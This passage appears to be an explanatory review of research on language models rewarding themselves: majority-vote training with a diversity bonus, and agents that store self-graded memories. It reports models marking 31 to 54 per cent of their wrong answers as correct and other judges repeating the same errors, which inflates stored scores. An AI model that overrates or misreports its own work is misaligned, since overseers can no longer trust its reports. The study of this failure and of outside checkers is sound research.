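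Suppose the model answers eight times and seven answers agree. The majority vote gives those seven a reward of 1 and the odd one out 0. The bonus is c times −log(the answer's share of the group), which is 0.13c for the majority and 2.08c for the odd one. The rare answer comes out ahead if its extra bonus exceeds the 1 that it loses in the vote:

1.95c > 1

This requires c to be above 0.514. If the program adds the bonus before dividing, the division scales everything by the same factor, so the threshold doesn't change.

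Dividing the votes by their standard deviation, 0.33 in this group, raises the majority's lead from 1 to 3.02. If the program adds the bonus after this division, the rare answer needs a c above 1.55, three times as much as if the program adds it before. For a model that still gives a variety of answers, the threshold is slightly lower, about 1.38. The difference grows with group size. For a nearly collapsed model and groups of 64, the threshold is 0.24 if the bonus is added before the division and 1.95 if it is added after.

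Hwang and Hwang tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 competition problems from MATH-500, chosen so that the model's initial favourite answer was wrong on half of them. Without a bonus, 66 to 79 per cent of the initially undecided problems had collapsed onto one answer after 200 steps. With a bonus of 0.6 added before the division, at most 2 per cent collapsed in each of the six runs. Adding the same bonus after the division made almost no difference, with 62 to 77 per cent collapsing. Further runs placed the threshold between 0.45 and 0.6 for a bonus added before the division and between 1.2 and 1.8 for one added after it, in line with the predictions.

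The effect on accuracy was mixed. The table compares the untrained model with the two trained versions. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is right, and pass@32 is the chance that at least one of 32 attempts is right. The last column shows accuracy when a separately trained process reward model picks one of 32 answers.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Best of 32, chosen by a scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
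| Before training | 0.354 | – | 0.603 |
| Majority vote, no bonus | 0.481 | 0.561 | 0.526 |
| Majority vote, bonus of 0.6 before division | 0.365 | 0.710 | 0.569 |

The collapsed model gave the best single answers. Its pass@1 of 0.481 is close to the 50 per cent of problems on which the answer it initially favoured was right, as expected from sharpening. The bonus preserved more right answers among the samples but lost nearly all the improvement in single attempts. For someone with a good scorer, the untrained model was better than either trained version.

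### Memories that an agent grades itself

A model can also reward itself without changing its weights. Some agents store their past attempts in memory with a score for each, and look up similar attempts for each new task. If nobody supplies the correct result, the agent scores its own work. A wrong attempt with a good score then becomes an example to follow, and the next attempt that copies it may also get a good score.

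In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) first measured how often models approve their own mistakes. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31 per cent of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41 per cent and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini 54 per cent. The researchers checked the three models' answers in slightly different ways, so the figures can't be used to rank the models.

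They then modelled what happens when such scores feed back into later work. Let p be the share of trusted memories that are wrong. The agent's error rate on a new task is

e = e₀ + κp

where e₀ is its error rate when every trusted memory is right and κ measures how much wrong memories mislead it. The agent approves a share ℓ of its wrong answers and a share s of its right ones, so the share of wrong answers among newly trusted memories is

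eℓ / [eℓ + (1 − e)s]

This becomes the new p, and the cycle repeats. It settles at a steady level if

κℓs / [e(ℓ − s) + s]² < 1

at that level. The left-hand side is the fraction of a small disturbance that survives one cycle, so it has the same role as the factor g in a loop with a microphone and a loudspeaker.

The researchers measured e₀ = 0.32, κ = 0.38, ℓ = 0.76 and s = 0.90 on BIRD, a test in which an agent answers 1,534 questions by writing database queries. If the memory starts with no mistakes, the share of trusted memories that are wrong rises to 0.28 after one cycle, then to 0.39, 0.43 and 0.44, and settles at about 0.45. The left-hand side of the condition is about 0.38 there, so the loop is stable. An agent that saw only wrong memories would still succeed 30 per cent of the time, which keeps the memory from becoming entirely wrong. If κ were 0.68 or more, such an agent would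 always fail and the memory could never recover.

The observed share was 0.42, close to the prediction. But this is a weaker test of the feedback than it appears, because putting the agent's overall error rate of 46 per cent into the formula for newly trusted memories also gives 0.42, without any assumption about how the errors arose. The value of e₀ is also far below the 47.6 per cent error rate of the same agent with no memory. This may be because correct memories help a great deal, or because the agent tends to have them for easier questions. The agent made more errors when its memories were wrong at every level of difficulty, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

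Asking another model to regrade the memories helped little. In the factual tests, stronger judges were more accurate but tended to overrate the same wrong answers as the original model. When three judges all agreed, they were right only 21 per cent of the time. Regrading by GPT-5.4 raised the correlation between stored scores and correctness from 0.22 to 0.32, while a checker that looked up outside evidence raised it to 0.81. Asadolahi and colleagues prove that, in their model of correction, a checker that fully repeats the original grader's errors cannot reduce the distortion, however cautiously the agent applies its verdicts.

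For the database task, the outside signal is the behaviour of the database. A checker called LUCID, which has no access to the correct answer, lowers a memory's score if the query crashes, times out, gives different results when repeated or returns nothing for a question that should have a result. It also lowers the score if the query searches for a name or other text that isn't in the question, which suggests that the agent copied it from another task. About 90 per cent of the memories LUCID flagged were wrong.

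The agent answered 52.4 per cent of the questions correctly without memory, 54.0 per cent with memories it graded itself and 56.9 per cent with LUCID. Self-graded memory was slightly better than none, even though it contained many wrong examples. LUCID's gain over self-graded memory was 1.9 percentage points in one run and 3.9 in the other, so the size of the gain is less certain than its direction.
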